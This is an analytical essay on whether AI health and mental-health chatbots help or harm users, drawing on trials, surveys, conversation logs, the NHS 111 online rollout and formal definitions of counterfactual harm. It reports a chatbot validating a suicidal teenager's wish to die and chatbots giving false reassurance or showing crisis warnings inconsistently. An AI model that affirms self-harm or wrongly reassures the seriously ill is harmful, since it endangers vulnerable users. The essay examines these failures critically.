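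The evidence is thinnest for the chatbots that most people now use. Thirteen of the 15 trials in the meta-analysis by Hang and colleagues tested programs that only select from prepared replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.41 on depression for LLM-based chatbots, but there were so few trials that the true effect could plausibly be anything from serious harm to a very large benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety.

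### The "better than nothing" argument

Supporters of AI advice often say that it is better than nothing. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Some people have no other source of help.
2. AI advice improves their decisions or their health on average.
3. It does not take the place of better help that they would otherwise have received.

If all three are true of a group of people, that group is better off with the advice.

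Jacobson makes the case in mental health, where he says "there are nowhere near enough providers to go around." He says the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that 137 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals, and says part of chatbots' appeal is the feeling that "something is better than nothing at all."

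Some of the doubts come from Jacobson's own team. Heinz, who led the Therabot trial with him, says that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the researchers warn again that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. These warnings are compatible with the view that a chatbot is better than nothing if the chatbot is supervised, but most people who turn to one at night have nobody supervising it.

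Other critics object to using chatbots as substitutes for people. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025) argues that most health care encounters call for recognition by another human being, though it too takes seriously the objection that chatbots may be available when people are not.

### Is there really nothing else?

When therapists are scarce, people may still get help from a family doctor, a friend, a crisis line or a self-help book. The workbook in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues did as much for people's symptoms as the AI app, and a health service could give a workbook to everyone on its waiting list at little cost. Even Therabot's designers assumed that other help existed, since the app offers a button to call the emergency services or a crisis line when it detects suicidal thoughts.

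Supporters can reply that available care doesn't help people who won't use it. Kuta and colleagues note that many people with mental illness want to handle problems alone, feel too busy for treatment or don't think they need it. For them, the realistic alternative to AI advice may well be no help at all. Almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving neither medication nor therapy when the trial began, but this doesn't show that they couldn't have found treatment or wouldn't have looked for it later.

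Both sides have a point, because some people would get no advice without AI, while others could get it elsewhere. We can't tell who is in which group from a shortage figure for a whole region.

### Can false reassurance outweigh the benefit?

The main objection to the claim that AI advice helps on average is that the advice may persuade someone with a serious illness to stay at home. How much this matters depends on what we assume that person would have done without it.

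If 1,000 people with emergencies would all otherwise do nothing, false reassurance can't keep any of them from going to hospital, except by stopping them from changing their minds later. But if they would otherwise rely on their own judgement, and they judge as well as the participants in the study by Schmieding and colleagues, about 675 would go and 325 would stay at home. A chatbot that persuaded 200 of those 325 to go would bring no net benefit if it also persuaded 200 of the 675, or about 30%, to stay at home.

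There is some reason for optimism, because software and people make different mistakes. Schmieding and colleagues found little or no relationship between the cases that symptom checkers got wrong and those that laypeople got wrong. In principle, people could gain from advice in the cases they misjudge and ignore it in the cases they judge correctly, but they would have to know which cases were which.

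In mental health, average results may not hold for the people at greatest risk. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (2025) points out that most chatbot studies concern mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. The trial of Limbic's app excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves or others, so its finding that the app was no less safe than a workbook doesn't apply to them.

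Finkelstein and Rizvi begin their essay *Therapy Should Be Hard. That's Why AI Can't Replace It* (2026) with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who told a chatbot that he wanted to die. According to the essay, the chatbot validated his wish instead of calling for help, and he died by suicide that night. A single case can't show what chatbots do on average, but this one shows why "better than nothing" is a weak defence of AI advice in a crisis. Affirming a wish to die can be worse than not replying, and the person can often call a crisis line instead.

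A supporter could answer that a chatbot can help people with mild problems and direct those in crisis to human help. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* (2026) recommends roughly this division of labour. It depends on the chatbot reliably recognising a crisis, which shouldn't be assumed, because the crisis banner in the ChatGPT Health study appeared inconsistently.

### Does it take the place of better help?

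AI advice can do harm by displacing help that the person would otherwise have used. Someone who feels a little better after talking to a chatbot may stop looking for a therapist or put off seeing a doctor. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) reports that some people already use chatbots in place of human therapy. Finkelstein and Rizvi warn that the comfort chatbots offer "can become a trap".

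The opposite can also happen. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which an AI support system improved both patients' attendance at therapy and their results. A chatbot could likewise persuade someone who had never considered treatment to ask for it. The trials of Therabot, ChatMind and Limbic's app lasted three to eight weeks, too short to show whether chatbot users were more or less likely to find a therapist within a year.

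Displacement can also affect a whole health service. If a chatbot makes a long waiting list more bearable, managers and politicians may feel less pressure to shorten it. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* raises a related concern when it warns against institutionalising chatbots as substitutes for psychotherapy. Supporters hope instead that chatbots will take on milder cases and leave professionals more time for the rest.

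A trial that randomly assigns patients can't show whether offering a chatbot leads a health service to hire fewer therapists, because both groups use the same service with the same number of therapists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that therapy helps 40 of every 100 people with depression and a chatbot helps 10. A service with 1,000 patients and no therapists could hire enough to treat 300 patients this year, which would help 120. Buying a chatbot for all 1,000 instead would help 100. Hiring the therapists and giving the chatbot to the other 700 would help 190. A trial comparing the chatbot with a waiting list would show the same benefit of 10 in every 100 whether the service then hired the therapists or used the result as a reason not to.

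## What would people who ask AI have done without it?

About six in ten Americans who ask AI about their physical health later see a doctor, and many use it to prepare for the visit. For them, AI advice mostly adds to the care they receive. Others have no doctor or can't afford one, and some skip a visit because of what a chatbot told them. Researchers can so far estimate only roughly how many users are in each group.

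Displacement occurs when someone uses AI in place of other care, such as describing chest pain to a chatbot instead of phoning a doctor. In new use, someone asks AI about a problem they would not have raised with anyone, such as a rash they would have ignored. Displacement does no harm if the person did not need a doctor, and new use can cause worry without doing any good.

Researchers can ask users what they would have done without AI, but users may misjudge this. Researchers can also read the records of users' conversations, but these don't show what happened afterward. A third option is to randomly give some people access to a chatbot and compare them with the rest, but such a trial covers only the people researchers can recruit.

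### Asking users

Two large American surveys cover why people turn to AI. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Gallup put most of its detailed questions to people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days.

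| Reason for asking AI | KFF (past year) | Gallup (past 30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a doctor | 19% | 14% |
| Had no regular doctor or could not get to see one | 18% | 16% |
| Wanted to look things up before a visit, or before deciding on one | 41% | 59% |

KFF counted only "major" reasons, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. People could also give several reasons, so the share of KFF respondents who either couldn't afford a doctor or couldn't get one could be anywhere from 19% to 37%.

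Those people are disproportionately young or poor. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason they used AI was having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. The alternatives to a chatbot therefore differ between rich and poor households.

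Without AI, some people who have no doctor may turn to search engines or social media instead. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and that about as many had used social media as AI. In a later KFF poll, similar shares of social media users cited cost or the lack of a doctor as a major reason for using it.

According to PBS, about three in ten users in the Gallup survey did not want to pay for a visit, which is different from being unable to pay. Some might have paid if they had no free alternative, which would make them cases of displacement. About two in ten were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and they may be more likely to be cases of new use.

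In the KFF survey, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. There was no such difference for physical health, where we would expect one if people asked mainly because they couldn't get care.

Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. Young people followed up less. 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health, and nearly six in ten of those users, or 21% of all adults under 30, did not see a doctor afterwards.

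These figures do not measure how often AI replaced a doctor's visit. Someone who asked about a diet or a mild cold may never have planned to see a doctor, and some of the people who did see one may have gone because of the chatbot's advice.

Gallup came closer to measuring displacement by asking directly about visits to a provider "you otherwise would have seen", the wording given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. Of the recent users, 14% said that AI information or advice had led them to skip such a visit in the past 30 days.

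Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million American adults, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 25% of adults have used AI for health information. A quarter of roughly 265 million adults is about 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The two questions may have captured different kinds of use, since 55% of recent users had used AI tools built into web searches, which some people may not think of as using AI.

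The 14% depends on people's guesses about what they would have done. It doesn't show how many of the skipped visits were needed, or how many people went a month later. Raynes and Maese also give no figure for visits that people made because of AI. About 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and some of them presumably saw a doctor sooner as a result.

Diaries can reduce errors of memory. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries over four weeks of how they used LLMs, then interviewed them. But these patients were already seeking care, and the researchers told them at the start that AI should not replace professional advice. This sensible precaution may have discouraged patients from using AI instead of professional advice, which a study of alternatives would need to detect.

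### Reading the logs

Records of conversations don't rely on people's memory, and they cover far more people. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, *Nature Health*, April 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, had an LLM categorise the conversations, and no person read the originals.

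General health information made up more than 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone close to them. The true share of personal questions may be higher, because someone who asks about a drug's side effects may be taking it.

Questions about symptoms and emotional problems became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that some of these questions would otherwise have gone to a clinician. But they point out that people have more time to think about themselves in the evening, and that low moods tend to peak then. Questions about academic work and medical paperwork also became less common at those hours, which may account for part of the rise in the share of questions about symptoms and emotional problems.

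OpenAI reports a similar pattern, with seven in ten American health conversations in ChatGPT taking place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This suggests that people lean towards the evening and night, although much of the share reflects how few hours of the day clinics are open. If people asked at a constant rate around the clock, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours, compared with 44% if they asked at a constant rate only from 7am to 11pm, when most people are awake.

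We can't tell what someone would have done without AI just from their location or the fact that they asked at 11pm. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, but many of the people who sent them may have had a family doctor nearby.

Some conversations suggest that AI leads people towards care. Among the Copilot conversations about getting care, 43% were about finding a nearby provider, clinic or specialist. These users were probably trying to see a professional, though the logs don't show whether they did.

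The person typing may not be the patient. About one in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. In the chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that only 46% to 64% of health conversations were clearly about the user's own health. When someone asks on behalf of a patient, the relevant comparison is with what that carer would have decided without AI.

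OpenAI describes how Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, found that it was high and went to hospital. The family's first explanation suggests that they might have waited if ChatGPT hadn't warned them. But OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, and a single story can't show how often such things happen.

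Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they could see what people asked but not whether those people later sought care or made better decisions. DeVerna and colleagues note that AI companies don't give outside researchers access to the conversations, so those researchers usually can't see even the questions. To measure displacement, someone would have to link conversations to medical records and find a comparison group of similar people who hadn't asked AI.

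### When England put its helpline online

Before LLMs were in common use, health services already faced the question of whether people would use an online service instead of an existing one. In England, people with urgent problems can phone NHS 111 for triage, and in 2017 the NHS added an online version. Chambers and colleagues write that planners saw the online version as key to reducing demand for the phone line, which took more than 1.27 million calls in September 2018.

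The NHS 111 online website doesn't seem to have reduced demand for the NHS 111 phone service. Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, studied calls before and after the launch in 18 of 38 areas. If the website were replacing phone calls, calls should fall most where and when people use it most. Simpson, Jacques and Nicholl (2022), in *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*, call this kind of analysis a dose–response model. For every 1,000 online contacts, triaged calls rose by 1.3%, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.4% to a rise of 2.9%. Staff on the phone line noticed no change in their workload.

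Turner and colleagues conclude that the website may have created new demand. But the number of calls can hold steady even if the website replaces some of them. If, to use invented numbers, the website replaced 100 calls and prompted 110 from people who would not otherwise have phoned, the total would rise by 10. In a survey of users, 35% of those who went online said they did not want to use the phone service, so the website probably didn't replace a call for most of that group. Others said they chose the website because it was quicker and more convenient, and some of them would probably have phoned without it.

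The survey also found that 31% of online users had no contact with any health service in the following week, compared with 16% of callers. The website may have reassured people, or it may have attracted people with milder problems. Online users were also less likely to report following the advice fully (67.5%, compared with 88% of callers). *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that only 8% of nearly 662,000 online sessions in April 2024 ended in advice to manage the problem at home. If the share was similarly small when Turner and colleagues did their survey, many of the 31% had stayed away from care that the website recommended.

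New use costs money even when it helps people. Turner and colleagues calculated that running both services would cost more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts moved online. Their study covered the early years of the website and had no control group, so other changes in the health service may have affected the number of calls.

### A chatbot before the appointment

The best evidence on how a chatbot changes what patients and doctors do is a field experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). It ran at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Patients there book directly with a specialist, usually about a day ahead, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes.

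The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors into two groups. Patients who booked online with one of the 117 doctors in the first group had a 50% chance of receiving a link to an LLM-based chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and gave personalised information. None of the patients of the other 62 doctors received the link. The researchers could then compare patients of the same doctor with and without access, and check whether meeting patients who had used the chatbot changed how doctors treated their other patients. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

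Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access to it. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients rarely brought up medicines or tests, but the chatbot did so in nearly six out of ten replies. It attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

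The visits changed in the same direction. On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | −1.5 | −9 |
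| Diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

Lower spending on medicines roughly offset higher spending on tests, so total spending did not clearly change. The effect on return visits was marginally significant and disappeared when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Doctors did not treat their other patients differently. Three to six months later, the difference in prescribing had faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have tests.

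The last column of the table is about six times the middle one because so few people used the chatbot. Out of 1,000 visits with access, about 171 patients used it, and 46 fewer visits ended with a prescription. If the offer had no effect on the 829 who ignored it, all 46 must have come from the 171 users:

effect of using = effect of offering ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

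That is a very large effect for conversations that averaged little more than one question and one reply. The estimate would be too high if the hospital's offer also influenced people who never opened the chatbot, for example by prompting them to look up their medicines elsewhere. It also applies only to patients like those who accepted the offer, who were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time.

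Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's advice to its developers' fear of liability, since a company may be blamed for recommending a harmful drug but not for suggesting an unnecessary test. Six widely used models showed the same pattern, recommending tests without reservation in 92% to 99% of mentions but medicines in only 10% to 56%. Liability may well play a part, but suggesting tests before drugs also makes medical sense when a chatbot can't examine anyone.

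### Why the experiment doesn't show who was better off

Access to the chatbot also seemed to make patients less satisfied and less willing to follow their doctor's advice. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access said they intended to comply fully, compared with 90% of those without it, and about 83% were very satisfied, compared with about 86%. Only 13% of patients responded, and those with access were less likely to respond, which could have distorted the comparison. Although patients with access were less likely to say they would comply fully, hospital records show no clear difference in how many bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests.

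In a survey of 171 doctors, those whose patients had access reported lower compliance, but they also tended to say that patients described their symptoms more clearly. Most of these differences are too small to be certain.

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot left patients better or worse off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients probably avoided drugs they didn't need, but others may have missed a useful treatment. The extra tests may have found hidden illnesses or wasted money. Patients who comply less may avoid unnecessary treatment or reject good advice. The researchers would have needed to measure patients' health to tell, but their closest measure was the number of return visits.

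Everyone in the main comparison was already seeing a doctor, so the experiment compares a doctor's visit after AI advice with a doctor's visit alone. It found no sign that people with access to the AI missed more appointments, which is some evidence against the idea that AI advice replaces visits among people who have already booked and paid. It can't show how many people would never have booked if they could have asked a chatbot first, or how AI advice affects people who would have stayed at home either way.

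A trial at Google has a similar limitation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical visit to one of two chatbots built on the same LLM, one with a structured routine and one simpler. Among those who answered a survey, about 74% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the simpler one. But nobody was assigned to prepare without AI, so the trial can't show whether either chatbot was better than none.

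It also shows how hard it is to study people who have access but may not use it. Only 1,656 of the 5,960 started, and the analysis covers 802 of them. A follow-up survey two weeks later got responses about only 95 conversations. Researchers would also struggle to find a control group without AI, because they can't stop people from opening ChatGPT at home. In Sichuan, doctors guessed that 16% of their patients without access to the hospital's chatbot had used some AI tool before the visit.

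To measure displacement, a trial would have to recruit people before they decided whether to see a doctor. It could randomly encourage some to use a chatbot, then track the doctor visits and health of everyone, including people who never used it.

### Stopping too early

Displacement can do harm even when the advice is good and people respond to it sensibly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this mathematically. A person who is unsure which of several situations they are in gets free advice from an AI. Before choosing what to do, they can spend money or effort to gather more information, such as a test result. The model measures the quality of the final decision without subtracting the money or effort spent on information.

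In this model, advice can make the final decision worse on average when three situations are possible, but not when there are only two. In one example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse, and a 10% chance of a severe one that treatment helps a lot. Treating without more information would do harm on average, so a patient without AI looks into it further. AI advice can make the patient confident enough to skip that step and miss information that would have improved the decision. As the advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they improve.

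The guarantee for two situations assumes that people can buy as much or as little information as they like, and pay according to how much uncertainty it removes. That doesn't fit medical care very well, because a doctor's visit costs much the same whether the patient is very unsure or only slightly unsure, and patients can't buy part of a visit.

Good advice can lead to more missed illness even when a symptom is either serious or not and the trouble of seeing a doctor stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a symptom that is serious in 100 of them. A doctor would recognise every serious case, and each person thinks a visit is worth the trouble if the risk is above 3%. Without AI, the risk is 10%, so all 1,000 go and doctors find all 100 cases. With AI, a chatbot reassures 750 people, 15 of whom are seriously ill, and warns the other 250, 85 of whom are. The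 risk among those it reassured is 2%, so they stay at home and only the other 250 go. Doctors now find 85 cases instead of 100.

These people have made a good trade by their own standard. A threshold of 3% means they would accept one missed case for about every 33 visits avoided, and they have avoided 50 visits for each missed case. Someone who counts only missed illnesses would still say that the chatbot did harm.

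The model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on people seeking health advice. In Sichuan, patients with access to the chatbot had more tests, not fewer, probably because it kept recommending them. So whether advice makes people stop looking for information early depends partly on what the chatbot tells them to do next. It also depends on what they would have done otherwise. If the 1,000 people in the example would all have stayed at home without AI, the same replies would have sent 250 of them to doctors, who would have found 85 serious cases.

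## What is the net effect when users have different alternatives?

Without the chatbot, some users would have phoned a doctor, some would have searched the web and some would have done nothing. The same advice can raise the risk for some users and lower it for others, so its net effect depends on how good the advice is and how many users have each alternative.

### Adding up the groups

Suppose we sort users into groups by what they would have done without AI. Let p(k) be the share of users whose alternative is k. Let r(k) be the share of that group who would have a bad outcome using the alternative, and r(AI,k) the share of the same group who would have one after AI advice. Out of N users, p(k) × N are in group k, so AI advice changes the number of bad outcomes in that group by p(k) × N × [r(AI,k) − r(k)]. Adding up all the groups (written Σ) and dividing by N gives the effect per user:

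net effect = Σ p(k) × [r(AI,k) − r(k)]

A negative result means that AI advice prevents bad outcomes overall.

In this example, all the numbers are invented. After AI advice, 12 of every 1,000 people have a serious bad outcome, whatever they would have done otherwise. Without AI, the figure is 6 for people who see a clinician, 13 for people who search the web and 20 for people who do nothing. The table applies these rates to two areas, one with few doctors and one with plenty.

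| Alternative to AI | Change in the group's bad outcomes per 1,000 | Share of users, few doctors | Effect per 1,000 users, few doctors | Share of users, plenty of doctors | Effect per 1,000 users, plenty of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | +6 | 20% | +1.2 | 60% | +3.6 |
| Web search | −1 | 50% | −0.5 | 30% | −0.3 |
| Nothing | −8 | 30% | −2.4 | 10% | −0.8 |
| All users | | 100% | −1.7 | 100% | +2.5 |

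The chatbot gives the same advice in both areas, and its users have 12 bad outcomes per 1,000. Where doctors are few, users would have had 13.7 per 1,000 without AI (0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 13 + 0.3 × 20), so AI advice prevents 1.7. Where doctors are plentiful, users would have had 9.5, so AI advice adds 2.5.

If the ratio of web searchers to people who do nothing stays at five to three, this chatbot does net harm once more than about 38% of its users would otherwise have seen a clinician. Surveys of what users would otherwise have done are too rough to show whether a real chatbot is above or below such a threshold.

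One person can also belong to different groups at different times. A parent who would phone the family doctor on a Tuesday morning may have nobody to phone on a Saturday night. It is therefore more accurate to treat p(k) as a share of questions than of people. The same chatbot could do net harm during clinic hours and net good at night.

### When AI advice works better for some groups than others

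The example assumes that AI advice is equally risky for everyone, which is unlikely. People without a doctor may be sicker than other users, or may describe their symptoms less well. Being sicker raises the risk with or without AI, so it doesn't necessarily make AI advice look worse. It may even leave more room for benefit if good advice can help with the illness. A poor description mainly worsens the AI advice, because someone who does nothing doesn't need to describe their symptoms.

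Suppose that, in the area with few doctors, the people who would have done nothing describe their symptoms so badly that the chatbot wrongly reassures many of them. Some who would have changed their minds and gone to hospital now stay at home, and the group's risk with AI rises from 12 to 22 per 1,000. AI advice is then slightly worse than no advice for this group, and the net effect changes from 1.7 bad outcomes prevented to 1.3 added. A trial that recruited only confident, articulate volunteers would miss this.

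Many people who would have seen a clinician still see one after asking AI, so AI advice may also do this group less harm than in the table. If half of the group still see a clinician and have the clinician's risk of 6, the group's average risk with AI is 9 instead of 12. In the area with plenty of doctors, added bad outcomes then fall from 2.5 to 0.7 per 1,000.

Differences between groups make it risky to apply a result from one place to another. Suppose the risk with AI is 9 per 1,000 for people who would have seen a clinician, 12 for web searchers and 14 for people who would have done nothing. Where doctors are few, the average is still 12. A researcher who applied that average to the area with plenty of doctors would predict 2.5 extra bad outcomes per 1,000. But the average there would be 10.4, because more users would otherwise have seen a clinician, so the true increase would be 0.9.

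The baseline rates are 20 bad outcomes per 1,000 people who do nothing and 6 per 1,000 people who see a clinician. This difference also doesn't show that clinicians prevent 14 bad outcomes per 1,000, because one group may be sicker than the other.

### Who is worse off when the total improves?

If a million people in the area with few doctors used the chatbot, they would have 1,700 fewer bad outcomes overall. The 200,000 who would otherwise have seen a clinician would have 1,200 more, double their previous risk, while everyone else would have 2,900 fewer. Reporting only the total would hide the increased risk for one user in five.

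A hypothetical example by the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl shows how large such differences could be. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, the drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, divide the men by whether they would have chosen to take the drug. Among the 70% who would have taken it, the drug lowers the death rate by 70 points. Among the 30% who would not, it raises the death rate by 70 points. A health service that knew only the average would give the drug to all the men.

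Trials seldom record what participants would have chosen, but researchers can sometimes work out how often people who would not choose a chatbot have bad outcomes when assigned one. They do this by combining a trial with records of people who chose freely. Suppose 70% of patients choose a chatbot when they can, and 10 per 1,000 of them have a bad outcome. In a trial that assigns people to a chatbot regardless of preference, 12 per 1,000 have one. The rate among the 30% who would have chosen something else must be (12 − 0.7 × 10) ÷ 0.3, or about 17 per 1,000. An insurer that planned to move all its patients to a chatbot would need to know this rate. The calculation works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of people, so it is simpler to ask participants about their usual alternative before assigning them.

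How much an unequal effect matters depends partly on fairness. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would feel differently about a policy if its victims all came from one identifiable group, such as a poor minority, than if chance had picked them. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up the harm to individuals, then adding a penalty if the average harm in a protected group exceeds the general average by more than a set margin. In the table, the people who lose are those with access to a clinician. Many people would find it harder to accept AI advice that harmed those with no other help.

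Knowing which group is worse off can also make the advice safer. A chatbot could ask whether the user can see a doctor soon, and urge those who can to go. If this brought that group's risk back down to 6 per 1,000, the chatbot would prevent 2.9 bad outcomes per 1,000 users where doctors are scarce, instead of 1.7.

### Two definitions of harm

A group that gains on average can still include people whom the advice harms, as in the example of the sudden headaches. Counterfactual harm counts everyone who does worse than they would have under the alternative, while interventionist harm is a fall in the average.

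Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual definition into a statistical measure, in a paper also called *Counterfactual harm*. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients. Treatment 2 also saves 40% of patients, compared with 30% for Treatment 1, so the net gain is the same. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, and that comparing survival rates can't explain why.

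By the interventionist definition, the two treatments are equally good if only survival matters, because they have the same average utility (the value given to each outcome). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that the average should cover people who share the features relevant to the decision. If we know that someone would otherwise see a clinician, that is one of those features. AI advice then harms this group in the interventionist sense, even where it lowers total harm across all users.

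Sarvet and Stensrud argue that their definition fits medical practice better. A doctor who picks one of two treatments with equal average results meets the accepted standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Nobody would normally accuse the doctor of breaking the rule "first, do no harm".

According to *The Application Matters* (2026), supporters of the counterfactual definition instead take that rule to mean that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Richens and colleagues build this into a score by subtracting an extra penalty for harm from the average utility. They tested it on a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, based on trial data, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. If the model is right, accepting a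 slightly smaller average benefit can sometimes greatly reduce counterfactual harm.

The counterfactual definition still needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues compare each option with a default, which could be no treatment, a placebo or standard care. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone would not count as harming any patients. Similarly, if the default is no advice, a company that withdrew a life-saving chatbot would not count as harming its users.

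### Why a trial can only set limits on counterfactual harm

A trial can measure interventionist harm because it needs only the average outcome under each option. Counterfactual harm depends on how the two outcomes combine in the same person, which nobody can observe. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the narrowest range that the data allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share of users whom AI advice harms is

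at least Σ p(k) × (the larger of r(AI,k) − r(k) and 0)

at most Σ p(k) × (the smaller of r(AI,k) and 1 − r(k))

The lower limit counts only groups whose risk rises, because a rise of 6 per 1,000 means the advice harmed at least 6 of every 1,000 people. The upper limit holds because AI advice can harm only people who have a bad outcome with it and would have had a good one without it.

In the original example with few doctors, AI advice harms between 1.2 and 12 people per 1,000. At the lower limit, everyone harmed is from the group who would have seen a clinician. The advice saves 1.7 more people per 1,000 than it harms, so it saves between 2.9 and 13.7. If researchers didn't know which users belonged to which group, the lower limit on harm would fall to zero, because the overall risk goes down.

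This uncertainty can affect whether a regulator approves the chatbot. Suppose the regulator gives each person harmed twice the weight of each person saved. The weighted result is then 1.7 minus the number harmed per 1,000 people, and it could be anywhere from +0.5 to −10.3. The regulator would approve the chatbot at one end of that range and ban it at the other, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. Kallus shows that a trial can give an exact answer only in special cases, such as when everyone in a group would have the same outcome under one of the options.

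The true number is probably well below the upper limit of 12. It would reach 12 only if everyone who has a bad outcome with AI would have been fine without it, and some illnesses do serious damage whatever advice people get. No trial can check how far below 12 the number is, so any estimate rests on an assumption.

Critics see this as a reason to avoid the counterfactual definition. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment on outcomes that never happened. Sarvet and Stensrud argue more narrowly in their rejoinder. They prove that, for two options and a yes-or-no outcome, whenever the data establish that some counterfactual harm occurred, they also establish that the average risk rose in some group. On this view, a careful comparison of group averages detects any counterfactual harm that the data can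 prove. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give possible harm that the data can't confirm.

### Ranking AI, search and no advice in pairs

With three or more options, the counterfactual definition can produce a circular ranking, as in the tuberculosis example by Sawant and Stensrud. The table gives the possible outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
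|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant disease (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a milder form of resistance (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Suppose we compare two options at a time and accept a new one if at least as many patients do better with it as do worse.

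- **Strong antibiotics against no treatment:** The half who recover do better than they could have done untreated. Those left with resistant disease do better only if they would otherwise have died, which adds at most one-sixth. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients therefore do better with strong antibiotics.
- **Weak antibiotics against strong ones:** The half who would get extensively resistant disease from strong antibiotics do better with weak ones. Up to one-sixth more do better by avoiding side effects. The range is again 1/2 to 2/3.
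- **Weak antibiotics against no treatment:** Most untreated patients keep their latent infection, and most patients on weak antibiotics get resistant disease, which is worse. Between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud explain that the circle arises because the rule counts people but ignores how much each person gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. They also show that better data would not necessarily remove the circle, because it can remain even if we know every patient's outcome under all three options.

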